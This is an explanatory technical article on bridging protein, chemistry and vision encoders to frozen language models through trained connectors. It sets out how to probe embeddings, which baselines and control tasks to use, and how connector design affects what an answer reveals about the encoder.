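# Questioning vision, protein and chemistry models through an attached language model

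## How a language model can answer questions about another model's vectors

Many machine-learning models handle only one kind of data. A vision model takes in images, a protein model strings of amino acids, and a chemistry model molecules. These models return labels, scores or other numbers, and cannot read a question or write a sentence. Since about 2021, researchers have addressed this by attaching such a model to a language model. A small trained map converts the specialised model's internal numbers into a form the language model can take as input, and the language model then answers questions about them in ordinary words.

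The specialised model is called the encoder and the trained map is the connector. Together with the language model, they form a bridged model. In the strictest version, both large models stay frozen, meaning that training adjusts only the connector. Such a system can answer surprisingly well, but it is much harder to tell why an answer was right, because the language model has a lot of knowledge of its own and the connector has usually been trained on labelled examples.

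### What the encoder computes, and why anyone would question it

ESM-C 600M, a protein model from the research organisation Biohub, is a typical encoder. It takes a protein's sequence, written with one letter per amino acid. The model turns each letter into a vector (an ordered list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which recalculates every vector using the others. It then outputs scores for the amino acids that could occupy each position. Users can also read the vectors after every layer, using a setting documented in Biohub's model card, *ESMC 600M*.

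An embedding is the vector, or list of vectors, that an encoder computes for one input. In *AI Mindmeld*, Golkar, Kovalic and Ho (2026) attached six protein and molecule encoders to three language models through what they call the Latent Interconnect Protocol (LIP). For the protein encoder ESM-C, they averaged the vectors over all positions in the protein, once at layer 33 and once at layer 36, and joined the two averages end to end. Every protein, whatever its length, becomes a list of 2,304 numbers. The information lies in how the whole list differs from the lists for other proteins, and a single number need not correspond to anything a biologist could name.

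ESM-C has no output for "binds DNA", but there is still reason to look for that property inside it. The ESM line goes back to Rives and colleagues, who trained a BERT-type model on 250 million protein sequences, according to the review *Generative models for protein sequence modeling*. This training hides some of the letters in a sequence and rewards the model for predicting them. Prediction is easier if the model has learned which sequences are related and which parts of the chain touch when it folds. Rives and colleagues used tests of distant kinship, local structure and contacts to show that their embeddings held such information. Biohub (2026) goes further, hypothesising that training on the sequences of all life makes a model internalise the rules of protein biology, though Biohub is describing its own product. The weaker idea that an encoder may hold more than its outputs show is enough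 to justify questioning it.

The usual way to check what an embedding encodes is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts one property from embeddings. Each new property needs its own labels and its own classifier. Asking questions in words is more flexible, at least in principle. In *Demystifying Embedding Spaces Using Large Language Models*, Tennenholtz, Chow and colleagues (2023) also wanted to describe points in an embedding space where no real item exists, such as a hypothetical film with no title or plot summary to look up.

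### Why a language model accepts a vector that stands for no word

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, looks up a vector for each one in a table, and computes only with those vectors. *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models* (Tsimpoukelli, Menick and colleagues, 2021) describes the arithmetic for a model with 32,000 possible tokens. If t₁, t₂, … are the vectors for the tokens in order, the model's layers compute a function f(t₁, …, tₗ₋₁) that gives a score to each of the 32,000 candidates for token number l. The model converts these scores to probabilities, picks a token, adds its vector to the list, and repeats the process.

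Only the table lookup requires a word as input. The rest of the model does arithmetic on vectors of a fixed width, so f runs on any vectors of that width, whatever their source. One can therefore skip the lookup at a chosen position and supply a vector that matches no entry in the table. Vectors supplied this way are called a soft prompt. One can also write a vector into the model's internal state at a chosen position and layer, which is called injection.

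The language model will produce some text from any vector of the right width, even a list of random numbers, so training is needed to make the text sensible. Every step in f is differentiable, so training can trace an error in the output words back through the frozen layers to the foreign vector, and from there to the parameters that produced it. After thousands of small corrections, those parameters produce vectors that make the unchanged language model write the right words.

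### One protein and one question

In one prompt from the LIP study, Golkar and colleagues tell the language model that an unknown protein follows as an embedding. The embedding goes in a reserved position called the slot, and the question comes after it: "Does this protein bind DNA? Answer Yes or No." In this example, the encoder is ESM-C and the language model is Kimi K2.6, which has a trillion parameters.

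1. ESM-C processes the amino-acid sequence, and averaging gives the embedding e of 2,304 numbers. Neither the sequence nor the protein's name enters the prompt.
2. The connector rescales each number by the mean and spread of that number over the proteins used for fitting. The result is z.
3. For each of six layers of Kimi (7, 13, 22, 33, 49 and 58), the connector computes a separate vector δ = Wz + b, as wide as Kimi's own internal vectors. W is a learned matrix and b a learned constant.
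4. Kimi processes the prompt. The slot begins with a learned vector that is the same for every protein. At each of the six layers the connector blends its δ into whatever the slot then contains.
5. The words of the question come after the slot, and Kimi's attention mechanism, which lets each position draw on earlier ones, carries the slot's contents into them.
6. At the answer position, the evaluation takes log p(Yes) − log p(No).

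The connector learned W and b from proteins in Swiss-Prot, a database of reviewed protein annotations. Training adjusted only the connector, using the differences between the language model's answers and answers built from the annotations. It covered several kinds of question, including nucleic-acid binding. On proteins held out of training, Golkar and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.93, averaged over all these kinds of question, depending on which of three protein encoders supplied the embedding. AUROC is the chance that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect.

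### Where a correct "Yes" can come from

Suppose the protein does bind DNA and the score favours Yes. Most people hope the explanation is that the information was in the embedding. On this explanation, ESM-C would have put DNA-binding proteins in a recognisably different region from the rest, the connector would have preserved the difference, and the language model would have turned it into a word.

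Training could lead the connector to produce the same Yes from an embedding that contains much less information. Suppose the vector encodes only the protein's family. The connector would still learn from the labels which families go with Yes, and would produce output that makes that answer more likely. The encoder would then supply only the family, while the link between family and DNA binding would be stored in W and b, learned from the database's annotations. If most training answers were Yes, the connector could even favor Yes for every protein without using any information from the embedding. Golkar and colleagues guard against this last problem by balancing positive and negative labels within each kind of question.

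An answer can also come from what the language model learned before it was attached. The model may tend to answer Yes to questions of this form. It may also combine a small cue with facts from its training text. In a hand-picked example from Tsimpoukelli and colleagues, the prompt contains a picture of an aeroplane and asks who invented it, and the system names the Wright brothers. Their image captions used general words in place of proper names, so the image contributed only "aeroplane" and the name must have come from the language model's training text. Similarly, a protein embedding could suggest only a familiar family, and the language model could then answer "binds DNA" from what it had read about that family.

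These possibilities can occur together, and the share of correct answers that owes nothing to the encoder can be large. Tsimpoukelli and colleagues measured this share by training blind versions of their system, in which every image was black. On VQAv2, a standard set of questions about photographs, the system given real images answered 29.5% correctly without having trained on such questions, and the blind version answered 26.2%. When they added VQAv2 examples to the training, the figures rose to 48.4% and 39.1%. The blind version gained about 13 points from the labelled questions and answers alone, so the 48.4% on its own would greatly overstate how much the images contributed.

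Ranking scores such as AUROC remove part of this problem. A bias towards Yes that is the same for every protein doesn't change their order, so a model with only that bias scores exactly 0.5. An AUROC above 0.9 on new proteins therefore means that the language model received information specific to each protein through the slot. That information could be about DNA binding itself, or about a family resemblance from which the connector or the language model inferred DNA binding.

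*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) reports that when one language model describes another's internal vectors, the descriptions on some existing test tasks seem to add nothing to what the describing model can get from the original input text. A method can therefore score well on those tasks without needing the vectors.

### Four claims that are easy to run together

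People who report a good score from a bridged model tend to say the encoder "knows" the property. This could be any of four claims, each of which needs different evidence.

| Claim | What it means for DNA binding | How it can be false |
|---|---|---|
| The property can be decoded from the embedding | A classifier fitted to embeddings and labels sorts new proteins correctly | The embedding does not separate binders from other proteins |
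| The connector passes it on | The vectors that the connector writes still separate binders from the rest | The map drops the difference, because no training question rewarded keeping it |
| The language model uses it | The answer changes when that difference in the injected vector changes | The language model answers from the wording of the question or from general knowledge |
| The encoder itself uses it | ESM-C's own amino-acid scores depend on the difference | The difference is a by-product that ESM-C's later calculations ignore |

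Correct answers are more informative than wrong ones. If answers about new proteins track the property, and only the embedding changes between prompts, then the embedding must contain something correlated with the property, and the connector must have preserved enough of it to affect the answer. A run of wrong answers doesn't show that the encoder lacks the information, because the fault could instead be in the connector or the language model.

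A bridged model's answers cannot show whether the encoder itself uses the property, because the bridge copies the embedding out of ESM-C and never uses ESM-C's amino-acid scores. Testing this would require altering the relevant part of the vector inside ESM-C, running the remaining layers, and checking whether the scores changed. The LIP study does not attempt this.

### From stitched vision networks to protein models

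The idea of joining trained networks through a small layer predates the language models now involved. In *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) asked whether separately trained vision networks capture the same information. They replaced the first layers of AlexNet, an image classifier, with the corresponding layers of another network. When the two parts were joined directly, the hybrid got more than 99% of images wrong. They then trained one layer of linear filters between the parts, a technique now usually called stitching. With this layer added, the early layers were interchangeable, but the deeper ones were more tied to their task. Replacing only the first convolutional layer gave an error of 43%, the same as for the intact AlexNet. Replacing all five gave an error of 50% if the donor network had trained on the same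 image collection and 65% if it had trained on photographs of places.

Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, gave the method an exact definition. Let A be a trained network with loss L(A), let r be the output of another network's lower layers, and let s be a stitching layer from some simple family S. The stitching penalty at layer ℓ is

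min over s in S of L(A₍>ℓ₎ ∘ s ∘ r) − L(A),

where A₍>ℓ₎ is the part of A above layer ℓ. In words, it is the extra loss that remains after fitting the best simple seam. "Simple" is doing real work here, since a powerful enough seam could learn the task by itself and make any donor look good. To check that theirs could not, Bansal and colleagues stitched in an untrained network with random parameters and found a high penalty, above all at the deeper layers. When they instead let the upper part of the network retrain freely, the result could fail to distinguish a trained donor from a random one. The same worry applies to every connector.

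Even a simple connector may produce the right answers without translating one model's representations into the other's. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) joined every ordered pair of sixteen small image classifiers at many combinations of layers. Accuracy was high whenever the sending layer was at the same relative depth as the receiving layer or deeper, even far deeper, although they had expected good results only between layers at similar depths. The deep layers may still have held all the information the task required, or the connector may have learned to produce artificial vectors, unlike any the receiving network normally computes, that happened to trigger the right label. Their follow-up measurements favoured the second explanation, but too weakly to settle the question. For a bridged model, then, a correct "Yes" when asked whether a protein binds DNA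 is poor evidence that the connector has translated the embedding into the language model's usual way of representing DNA binding.

In 2021, Tsimpoukelli and colleagues introduced Frozen, the first widely known system to feed images to an unchanged language model as a prefix. A vision network turned each image into one vector, and a linear map converted that into two vectors, each as wide as a word's, which went before the text. They trained the vision network and the map on about three million captioned images. When they fine-tuned the language model as well, accuracy on VQAv2 without task training dropped from 29.5% to 24.0%. But they trained the vision network from scratch, through the language model, so their results could not show what information an independently trained vision model's vectors contain. A later experiment, LiMBeR, froze the vision model too and trained only a linear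 map.

The method then spread beyond pictures. Tennenholtz and colleagues applied it to embeddings of films and film-goers' tastes, first training the connector alone and then fine-tuning the language model along with it. Scientific encoders followed, and Golkar and colleagues list systems that describe proteins, molecules, cells and stars from their embeddings. Most of these systems fine-tune the language model, which may be sensible for a product but complicates any claim about the encoder, because training can also store the answers in the language model's parameters. In the LIP study, all the pretrained models stay frozen, and each of the eighteen pairings of an encoder with a language model has a separately trained connector.

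## Measuring what the encoder holds before a language model is attached

Golkar and colleagues tested each of their six encoders without a language model before training any connector. When a bridged model gives wrong answers, it is impossible to tell from the answers alone whether the encoder, the connector or the language model is at fault. Probes also provide a reference point for good answers, because an AUROC of 0.85 could be close to the best that the embedding allows or far below it. Golkar and colleagues had to fit probes to be able to report that their strongest connectors matched them on the kinds of question used in training.

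### Choosing a layer and fitting a probe

ESM-C computes a vector for every amino acid at every layer, so the tester has to decide which vectors to use. For questions about whole proteins, the usual choice is to take one layer and average its vectors over the n positions in the chain:

h̄ = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ) / n.

Averaging removes information about position in the protein chain, so the average suits questions like "Does this protein bind DNA?" but not "Which part of it touches the DNA?"

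A linear probe for a yes-or-no property then computes

p = σ(w · h̄ + b),

where w holds one weight for each number in the embedding, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Fitting finds the w and b that best predict the labels of the training proteins, usually with a penalty on large weights. Every property needs its own w and b at every candidate layer, which is cheap because the encoder runs only once per protein.

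The tester scores the probes on objects that were not used to fit them. For proteins, a random split is not enough, because evolution produces families of near-copies, and a probe can score well on a held-out protein just because a close relative was in the training set. To address this, Bigot, Bhasin and colleagues (2026), in *Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models*, clustered 10,400 proteins at 30% sequence identity and assigned whole clusters to the training, validation or test set. Golkar and colleagues also split their data by cluster, using five folds and holding out each in turn.

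Their probes covered a range of properties, including, for proteins, the effects of mutations, which they predicted from the difference between the mutant's embedding and the original protein's. They then chose one or two layers per encoder that did well on different tasks, and joined the two vectors end to end if this improved results on at least one task. For ESM-C they used layers 33 and 36, and for PGLM, another protein encoder, only layer 24. For ChemFM, a chemistry encoder, they used layer 17 twice, once averaged over the molecule and once at the last token. People made the final choices after looking at the curves. These curves are a reasonable guide to which layers to use within one encoder, but a poor way to rank encoders, because the curves for different encoders average over different sets of properties.

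Many people skip this step and use the last layer. Joeres, Senatorov and colleagues (2026), in *Task- and dataset-specific information in protein language models*, tested that choice on 13 protein models and 15 tasks. With linear probes, the last layer was best in only 21% of 186 combinations. That percentage alone doesn't show that the choice matters, because with dozens of similar layers the last would seldom be best even if the choice made no difference. The gain from switching to the best layer was often marginal, though it reached 37% in one case. Most models improved steadily with depth on tasks about single amino acids, but on tasks about whole proteins, scores typically peaked somewhere in the middle and then declined. Joeres and colleagues attribute this to the training objective, because the last layers prepare the prediction of individual amino acids, for which a summary of the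 whole protein is of limited use.

Searching for the best layer doesn't need much data. In tests with the ESM-2 models, 15% of a dataset was enough to find a layer that reached at least 95% of the best score. But the winning layer's score on the data used to select it is slightly too high, so the tester should measure it again on fresh objects. Golkar and colleagues also warn that layer probes can expose the labels of questions that they later withheld from the connector's training. A test of untrained questions is cleaner if their labels aren't used to choose the layer.

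### What it means for an embedding to hold a property

ESM-C computes its embedding from the amino-acid sequence and nothing else, and information theory limits what such a computation can achieve. Write X for the sequence, Y for the property and g for the encoder. The mutual information I(X;Y) measures how much knowing X reduces the uncertainty about Y. The data processing inequality states that for any function g,

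I(g(X);Y) ≤ I(X;Y).

No encoder, however well trained, can put information about DNA binding into an embedding if the sequence did not already contain it.

A network can reach this limit without training. Suppose g has random weights but is invertible, so the input can be recovered exactly from the output. The inequality also applies to the inverse of g, which gives I(X;Y) ≤ I(g(X);Y), so the two quantities must be equal. Averaging over positions could lose information, but if no two proteins in a collection get the same embedding, each embedding identifies its sequence and nothing is lost within that collection. By this measure, ESM-C, a random network and the plain string of letters all contain the same amount of information about DNA binding.

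So anyone who says that ESM-C "holds knowledge" of DNA binding has to mean that its computation has made the property easy to extract. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned this idea into a definition. Let V be the set of predictors that someone is able to use, for example all linear probes. A predictor f in V takes x and assigns a probability f[x](y) to each possible answer y. Its loss on one case is −log of the probability that it gave to the right answer. The uncertainty that remains after seeing X is the average loss of the best predictor in V:

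H_V(Y|X) = inf over f in V of E[−log f[x](y)].

H_V(Y|∅) is the same quantity for predictors that see no input and can only learn how common each answer is. The usable information is the difference:

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X).

This equals ordinary mutual information if V contains every possible function. If V contains only linear predictions of a number, with errors of fixed spread, it equals the R² of linear regression up to a scale factor.

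Computation can increase usable information, though it cannot increase mutual information. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with encryption. An encrypted message has the same mutual information with any fact about the original message as the original itself, because unlimited computing power could recover one from the other. But a program built to classify ordinary text can extract almost nothing from the encrypted version. Decrypting the message increases the usable information because it does work the program could not do. An encoder does something similar for a linear probe. The probe cannot compute how a protein folds from its sequence, but it can detect a consequence of the fold if the encoder's layers have already computed one.

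*Probabilistic Contrastive Pretraining for Multi-task ADME Property Prediction* (2026) fitted a linear probe to frozen molecule embeddings for each of 17 basic descriptors that a standard chemistry program computes directly from the molecule's structure. Because the structure determines every descriptor, here too the probes could only measure how accessible the encoder had made them.

The result depends on V. As Joeres and colleagues note, a more expressive probe can recover more than a linear one. For a bridged model, V is the set of functions that the connector and the frozen language model can compute together, across all settings of the connector. In the LIP study's main design, the connector's maps are linear, but the language model adds many nonlinear layers after them, so the bridged model might still report a property that a linear probe misses. Vision-language models also sometimes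 give wrong answers about things that a probe can recover from their vectors, so a good probe score doesn't guarantee correct answers.

### What a probe's score has to beat

The most direct baseline for a probe is an untrained encoder with the same architecture and random weights, read at the same layer and pooled in the same way. An AUROC of 0.5 is the wrong standard because many properties are partly accessible before any training. *Diffusion Sequence Models for Enhanced Protein Representation and Generation* (2025) used a randomised copy of ESM2, an earlier protein model in the ESM line, as this baseline. The same team had previously found that a random network still places similar inputs close together. Since related proteins tend to have related functions, a probe on random weights can score fairly well from family resemblance alone.

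If a probe does better on the trained encoder than on the untrained copy, training helped, but the comparison doesn't show which kind of training was responsible. MIMIC, one of the protein encoders in the LIP study, was trained on protein structures and written descriptions of function as well as sequences (*MIMIC*, Golkar, Kovalic and colleagues, 2026). If a probe can predict DNA binding from MIMIC's embeddings, the encoder may have learned this property from text that stated it, perhaps even text about proteins the tester regards as held out.

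Probes also need to be compared with classifiers trained on simple features of the input, which is easy to do. Bigot and colleagues tested whether protein embeddings separate viral proteins from cellular ones. They fitted the same kind of classifier to sequence length (one number), the share of each amino acid (20 numbers) and the share of each adjacent pair (400 numbers). The embedding probes beat the best of these at every model size and reached an AUROC of 0.97 or more for the larger models. For other questions, a simple feature is enough. One of the LIP study's questions, whether a protein has more than 320 amino acids, can be answered perfectly from sequence length, so a probe can show that the embedding preserves length but not that the encoder has discovered anything.

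In chemistry, simple features are a strong baseline. A molecular fingerprint lists which small groups of atoms occur in a molecule, or how often, and involves no learning. Praski, Adamczyk and Czech (2025), in *Benchmarking Pretrained Molecular Embedding Models for Molecular Representation Learning*, compared 28 pretrained models with a fingerprint on 25 datasets. Only one model, CheMeleon, did better than the fingerprint, and further tests on other data showed no definite advantage for either. A tester who finds that a chemistry embedding predicts toxicity should therefore assume that a fingerprint would do as well, until a baseline test shows otherwise.

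But the comparison has to be fair to both sides. *Self-Supervised Pretraining of Molecular Graph Encoders with LeJEPA* (2026) used a random forest, a classifier that builds many decision trees and tests only a sample of the input columns at each branch. It tested about 45 of the fingerprint's 2,048 columns at a time but only about 11 of the embedding's 128, which favours the fingerprint. It is more useful to test whether the embedding adds anything to the fingerprint, but the set-up matters here too. When the researchers appended all 128 columns, fewer than three of them were available at a typical branch, and most of the 128 carried noise. A truncated embedding did improve on the fingerprint alone.

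To check the procedure itself, the tester shuffles the training labels, refits the probe and expects a score near 0.5 on the real test labels. If repeated shuffles keep giving higher scores, the real labels are influencing the result by some other route, for example because the tester tried many layers and kept the one with the best test score. A score near 0.5 doesn't rule out the same protein appearing in both the training and the test set, because the training copy then carries a random label. Nor does it rule out shortcuts such as protein length or family, because shuffling breaks their link with the labels as well as the link between the labels and DNA binding.

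The last comparison concerns the probe's capacity to memorise. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that predict a word's part of speech from the vectors of ELMo, an early language model. As a control task, they gave every distinct word a random part of speech and kept it fixed wherever the word occurred. Because the labels are random, a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They defined selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes are about equally accurate on the real task, but the second is weaker evidence that the vectors encode part of speech, because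 it can memorise arbitrary labels almost as well.

Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's higher accuracy may come from making word identity easier to read.

Control tasks designed for words don't carry over directly to proteins. Each protein usually appears only once, so learning its random label doesn't help a probe predict the label of another. The tester needs groups that occur in both the training and test data. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shows one way to do this, grouping vectors by their position in a chain of reasoning. One control gives each group a fixed random label. Another shuffles the real labels within each group, so that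 a probe can still learn which groups have many positive cases but can't tell the members apart. Selectivity is then the difference between the probe's AUROC on the real task and its AUROC on the control. For proteins, the groups could be broad structural classes or kingdoms of life, but not the families used to separate the folds, because no family appears in both the training and test data.

There are good objections to relying on selectivity alone. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that the ideal model for a control task is a pure memoriser, which makes the control task an odd basis for comparison with a task that has real structure. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that its method scored 74.48% on a control task, which would make it the least selective probe tested, although other evidence in the paper suggested the opposite. Low selectivity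 is a reason to try a simpler probe or less training data, but it is weaker grounds for concluding that the embedding lacks the property.

Golkar and colleagues describe no untrained-encoder or composition baseline for their layer probes. Such baselines matter little for choosing between layers of the same encoder, but without them the probe scores can't be used to determine how much of the accessible information came from the encoder's training.

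### A worked example

In this example with invented numbers, half the proteins in a test set bind DNA, and a tester fits a linear probe to each of several inputs. With no input, the best prediction is a 50% probability of binding for every protein, which gives a loss of 1 bit per protein with base-2 logarithms. The usable information in an input is 1 bit minus its probe's average loss.

| Input to the probe (invented results) | AUROC | Usable information, in bits |
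|---|---|---|
| Trained encoder's embedding, training labels shuffled | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Sequence length | 0.58 | 0.01 |
| Amino-acid composition | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| Untrained encoder's embedding | 0.83 | 0.27 |
| Trained encoder's embedding | 0.94 | 0.55 |
| Trained encoder's embedding plus composition | 0.95 | 0.59 |

The composition score is high because DNA is negatively charged and proteins that bind it tend to be rich in positively charged amino acids. The untrained encoder scores slightly higher, so it is the baseline to subtract. Training raised the encoder's AUROC from 0.83 to 0.94. This gain of 0.11 is a quarter of the trained encoder's 0.44 improvement over guessing.

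Other scales make the same gain look larger. With the untrained encoder, an AUROC of 0.83 means that the probe puts 17% of binder and non-binder pairs in the wrong order. With the trained encoder, the AUROC is 0.94 and the probe gets only 6% wrong, about two-thirds fewer errors. In bits, the usable information roughly doubles. All of these descriptions are correct, but giving only one may make readers suspicious, so it is safest to print the baseline next to the score. The choice of zero point also matters, because if random vectors count as 0 and the trained encoder as 1, the untrained encoder already gets 0.75.

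The bottom row shows how much the embedding adds for someone who already knows the composition. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) calls this usable conditional information. Here it is 0.59 − 0.21 = 0.38 bits, so the embedding records much more than how much positive charge a protein has.

Suppose the tester shuffles the real labels within broad structural classes, refits the probe, and still gets an AUROC of 0.70. Knowing the class is then enough to reach 0.70, and the remaining 0.24 depends on differences between proteins of the same class. Each gap in AUROC needs an error bar, which the tester can get by repeatedly resampling the test proteins and scoring both probes on the same sample each time. With only a few dozen binders in the test set, a gain of 0.11 might be within sampling error.

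### When the encoder doesn't use what a probe can find

Even a probe that passes all these tests shows only that the property can be extracted from ESM-C's vectors, not that the encoder uses it. Training doesn't remove a pattern from the vectors just because later layers don't use it, so the DNA-binding signal could be a by-product of something the encoder does use, such as the protein's family or charge.

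A probe can detect a property much better than a measure of the encoder's own output does. In their study of viral proteins, Bigot and colleagues compared their probes with the encoder's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts hidden amino acids. Viral proteins tend to have higher perplexity, so perplexity alone can serve as a detector. With each method's threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of cellular proteins, the probe on the largest ESM-C model caught 96.7% of viral proteins and perplexity caught 39.2%. The encoder may still use viral identity in its predictions. Perplexity compresses all of those predictions into one number, and an encoder that recognised viral proteins and adjusted for them would predict them better, lowering their perplexity and making them harder to detect this way.

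A direct test removes the property and checks whether the encoder's predictions suffer. In research on language models this is known as amnesic probing. Let w be the probe's direction, scaled to length 1. At the chosen layer, the tester replaces the vector h at every position with

h′ = h − (w · h)w,

which deletes the part of h that lies along w and leaves the rest alone. Because the operation is linear, deleting w at every position also deletes it from the average that the probe reads. A new probe may still find the property along another direction, so the tester removes that one as well and continues until no linear probe does better than chance. The encoder's remaining layers then run on the altered vectors, and the tester measures how much worse its predictions of hidden amino acids have become. Deleting any direction may do some damage, so the comparison is with deleting the same number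 of random directions. If removing the DNA-binding directions hurts clearly more, and especially if it hurts most on proteins that bind DNA, the encoder was using something that lay along them.

Even if deleting the directions that encode DNA binding causes damage, the encoder may not have been using DNA binding. If those directions also encoded positive charge, losing the charge could have caused the damage, so the tester should check whether probes for charge and other related properties still work after the deletion. ESM-C's layer 36 is its last, with only the final scoring step after it, so a test of whether later layers use the property has to intervene earlier. A lack of damage is harder to interpret. The encoder may not have used the property, it may have kept a nonlinear copy that no linear probe could detect, or later layers may have recomputed the property from what was left. If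 a new probe fitted a few layers later can decode the property again, the deletion did not keep it from the rest of the network.

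## Building and training the connector

A connector has to produce vectors that a language model can use, whereas a probe only has to produce a single score. The connector's builder must decide what form the map takes, how many vectors it produces, where they enter the language model, and whether to train the language model too. These choices affect how well the bridged model answers and how easily a tester can trace a good answer back to the encoder. The designs with the best scores tend to be harder to interpret.

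### A linear map or a small network

The simplest connector is

v = We + b,

where e is the embedding, v is a vector as wide as the language model's internal vectors, and training sets W and b. Strictly speaking this is an affine map, but most papers call it linear. If e has 3,072 numbers and v has 4,096, then W has 3,072 × 4,096 = 12,582,912 entries and b has 4,096, which makes 12,587,008 parameters. Each number in v is a weighted sum of the numbers in e, plus a constant. The map can rotate, stretch or discard directions in the embedding, but it can't compute something like "exactly one of these two features is present".

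A small network can. The usual choice is a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with two layers,

v = W₂ φ(W₁e + b₁) + b₂,

where φ is a simple nonlinear function applied to each number separately. With 4,096 numbers in the middle, the same case needs 29,368,320 parameters. Zhuang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Vector-ICL*, fed single vectors from many kinds of encoder into frozen language models. They found that a linear map was often enough, but suggest that data such as time series and graphs may need a nonlinear one.

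An MLP connector can score much higher than a linear one. In *SAVERA*, Shen, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained several connectors between the same two frozen models, the vision model DINOv2 and the language model Vicuna-7B, using the same captioned images. On COCO-QA, a set of short questions about photographs, the linear map answered 21.3% correctly, a two-layer MLP 33.5%, and a map that could only rotate the image vectors 25.1%. A rotation is a linear map, so training did not find the best linear connector, and some of the MLP's lead probably came from being easier to train.

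The training objective matters too. *Bridging Vision and Language Spaces with Assignment Prediction* (Park, Lee and Sohn, 2024) used a single linear layer but added a second objective, which pushed each image and its caption towards the same words in the language model's vocabulary. Its captions scored 75.3 on CIDEr, which measures agreement with human-written captions, compared with 54.9 for an earlier linear map between the same two models trained on captioning alone. A tester whose linear connector fails should therefore try a different training objective before deciding that a linear layer is too simple.

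The MLP's extra power is also a drawback when the aim is to learn about the encoder. Suppose a protein binds DNA only if it has both a certain fold and a positively charged patch, and the embedding records the two separately. A linear connector can pass on both facts, and the language model then has to combine them. An MLP can combine them itself and write the result into the prompt, so the bridged model may answer correctly even though neither the encoder nor the language model combined the facts. One check is to train the same connector on embeddings from an untrained copy of the encoder, much as Bansal and colleagues stitched in a random network to test their stitching layers. If the scores stay high, the encoder's training can't explain them.

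A more powerful connector doesn't necessarily pass on more information. Shen and colleagues ran the same diagnostic tests on image vectors before and after their nonlinear connector. Accuracy fell from 76.1% to 65.5% on spatial relations and from 66.6% to 59.8% on object recognition.

### One vector or many

A vision encoder usually returns a vector for every small patch of the image. DINOv2 returns 576 of them at the resolution Shen and colleagues used. The connector can map each one separately, but a prompt with 576 extra positions takes a lot of compute to process, because attention compares positions with one another.

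Two influential systems dealt with this through learned queries. A query is a trained vector that the connector compares with every patch vector. Its output is an average of the patch vectors, weighted by how well each matches the query. The number of queries fixes the number of output vectors, however large the image. Flamingo (DeepMind, 2022) used 64 queries per image, and BLIP-2 (Salesforce, 2023) used 32. Flamingo also inserted new cross-attention layers between the frozen layers of its language model, so that text positions could draw on image vectors that were not in the prompt. *CoME-VL* (2026) argues for this design on the basis of computation. The prompt keeps its length of Nₜ text positions, and each cross-attention layer needs computation proportional to Nₜ × Nᵥ, where Nᵥ is the number of image vectors. Putting the image vectors in the prompt makes the computation for attention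 grow with (Nₜ + Nᵥ)².

Most of the connectors in recent papers are simpler. Qwen2.5-VL joins the vectors of four neighbouring patches end to end and passes the result through a two-layer MLP, according to *Lost in Embeddings* (2025). *QwenVLConnector* (2026), a medical system, also feeds its MLP the average of the encoder's lower sixteen layers and the average of its upper sixteen. *LLaVA-UHD v4* (Fang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compared an MLP that merges neighbouring patches with a query-based connector under matched conditions, and the MLP scored higher in all five settings. Its lead was 3.6 to 6.9 points when the connectors cut the number of vectors fourfold, but only 0.4 points when they cut it sixteenfold and had the most training data. Fang and colleagues think the MLP does better because merging keeps neighbouring patches together, whereas queries have to learn the layout of an image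 from scratch. Query-based connectors also did worst in the comparison by Shen and colleagues, scoring 17% to 18% on COCO-QA. Some designs still use cross-attention, such as CoME-VL, which uses it to line up the outputs of two vision encoders.

Many protein systems avoid the problem by averaging over the whole chain, at a cost that depends on the question. Suppose a mutation changes the vectors h₁ … hₙ to h′₁ … h′ₙ. The average then moves by

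(1/n) Σᵢ (h′ᵢ − hᵢ).

Averaging over a protein of 400 amino acids would shrink the effect of a mutation 400-fold if only the vector at the mutated position changed. In practice, the encoder's layers mix information between positions, so other vectors change too and some trace of the mutation survives. Still, if a bridged model with a pooled embedding gives a wrong answer about a mutation or a binding site, the encoder's separate vectors may well have contained the right information. Producing several vectors from the average won't recover information that was lost in averaging.

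Giving the language model a vector for every amino acid keeps the local detail, but those vectors probably also reveal which amino acid is at each position. The language model could then have something close to the sequence, and might answer from its training data about similar sequences.

### Writing at the input or at deeper layers

Systems with a frozen language model typically supply the connector's output as a soft prompt. This is easy to build because much existing software accepts vectors in place of words. However, the language model's early layers then process the connector's vector as if it were a piece of a word. In deeper layers, the state at a name's last token already reflects the whole name and the text before it. A connector that inserts its output at those layers can aim to match this more processed state directly.

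Injecting at deeper layers requires access to the model's internals and a separate map for each layer. Kimi K2.6 has 61 layers and an internal width of 7,168, according to NVIDIA's *Kimi K2.6* page. A linear map from ESM-C's 2,304 numbers to that width has 16,522,240 parameters. Six such maps have about 99 million parameters, and a map for every layer would bring the total to about a billion. Golkar and colleagues limited themselves to six layers to keep the parameter count down.

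In this design the connector receives only the embedding, not the question. It can't write "Yes" into the slot, because "Yes" would be wrong for half the questions someone might ask about the same protein. It has to write vectors that let the language model answer many different questions correctly. This safeguard against the connector answering the question itself is weaker in systems such as the full version of SAVERA, where the connector also receives the prompt. That connector can select evidence to suit the question, and may do part of the answering.

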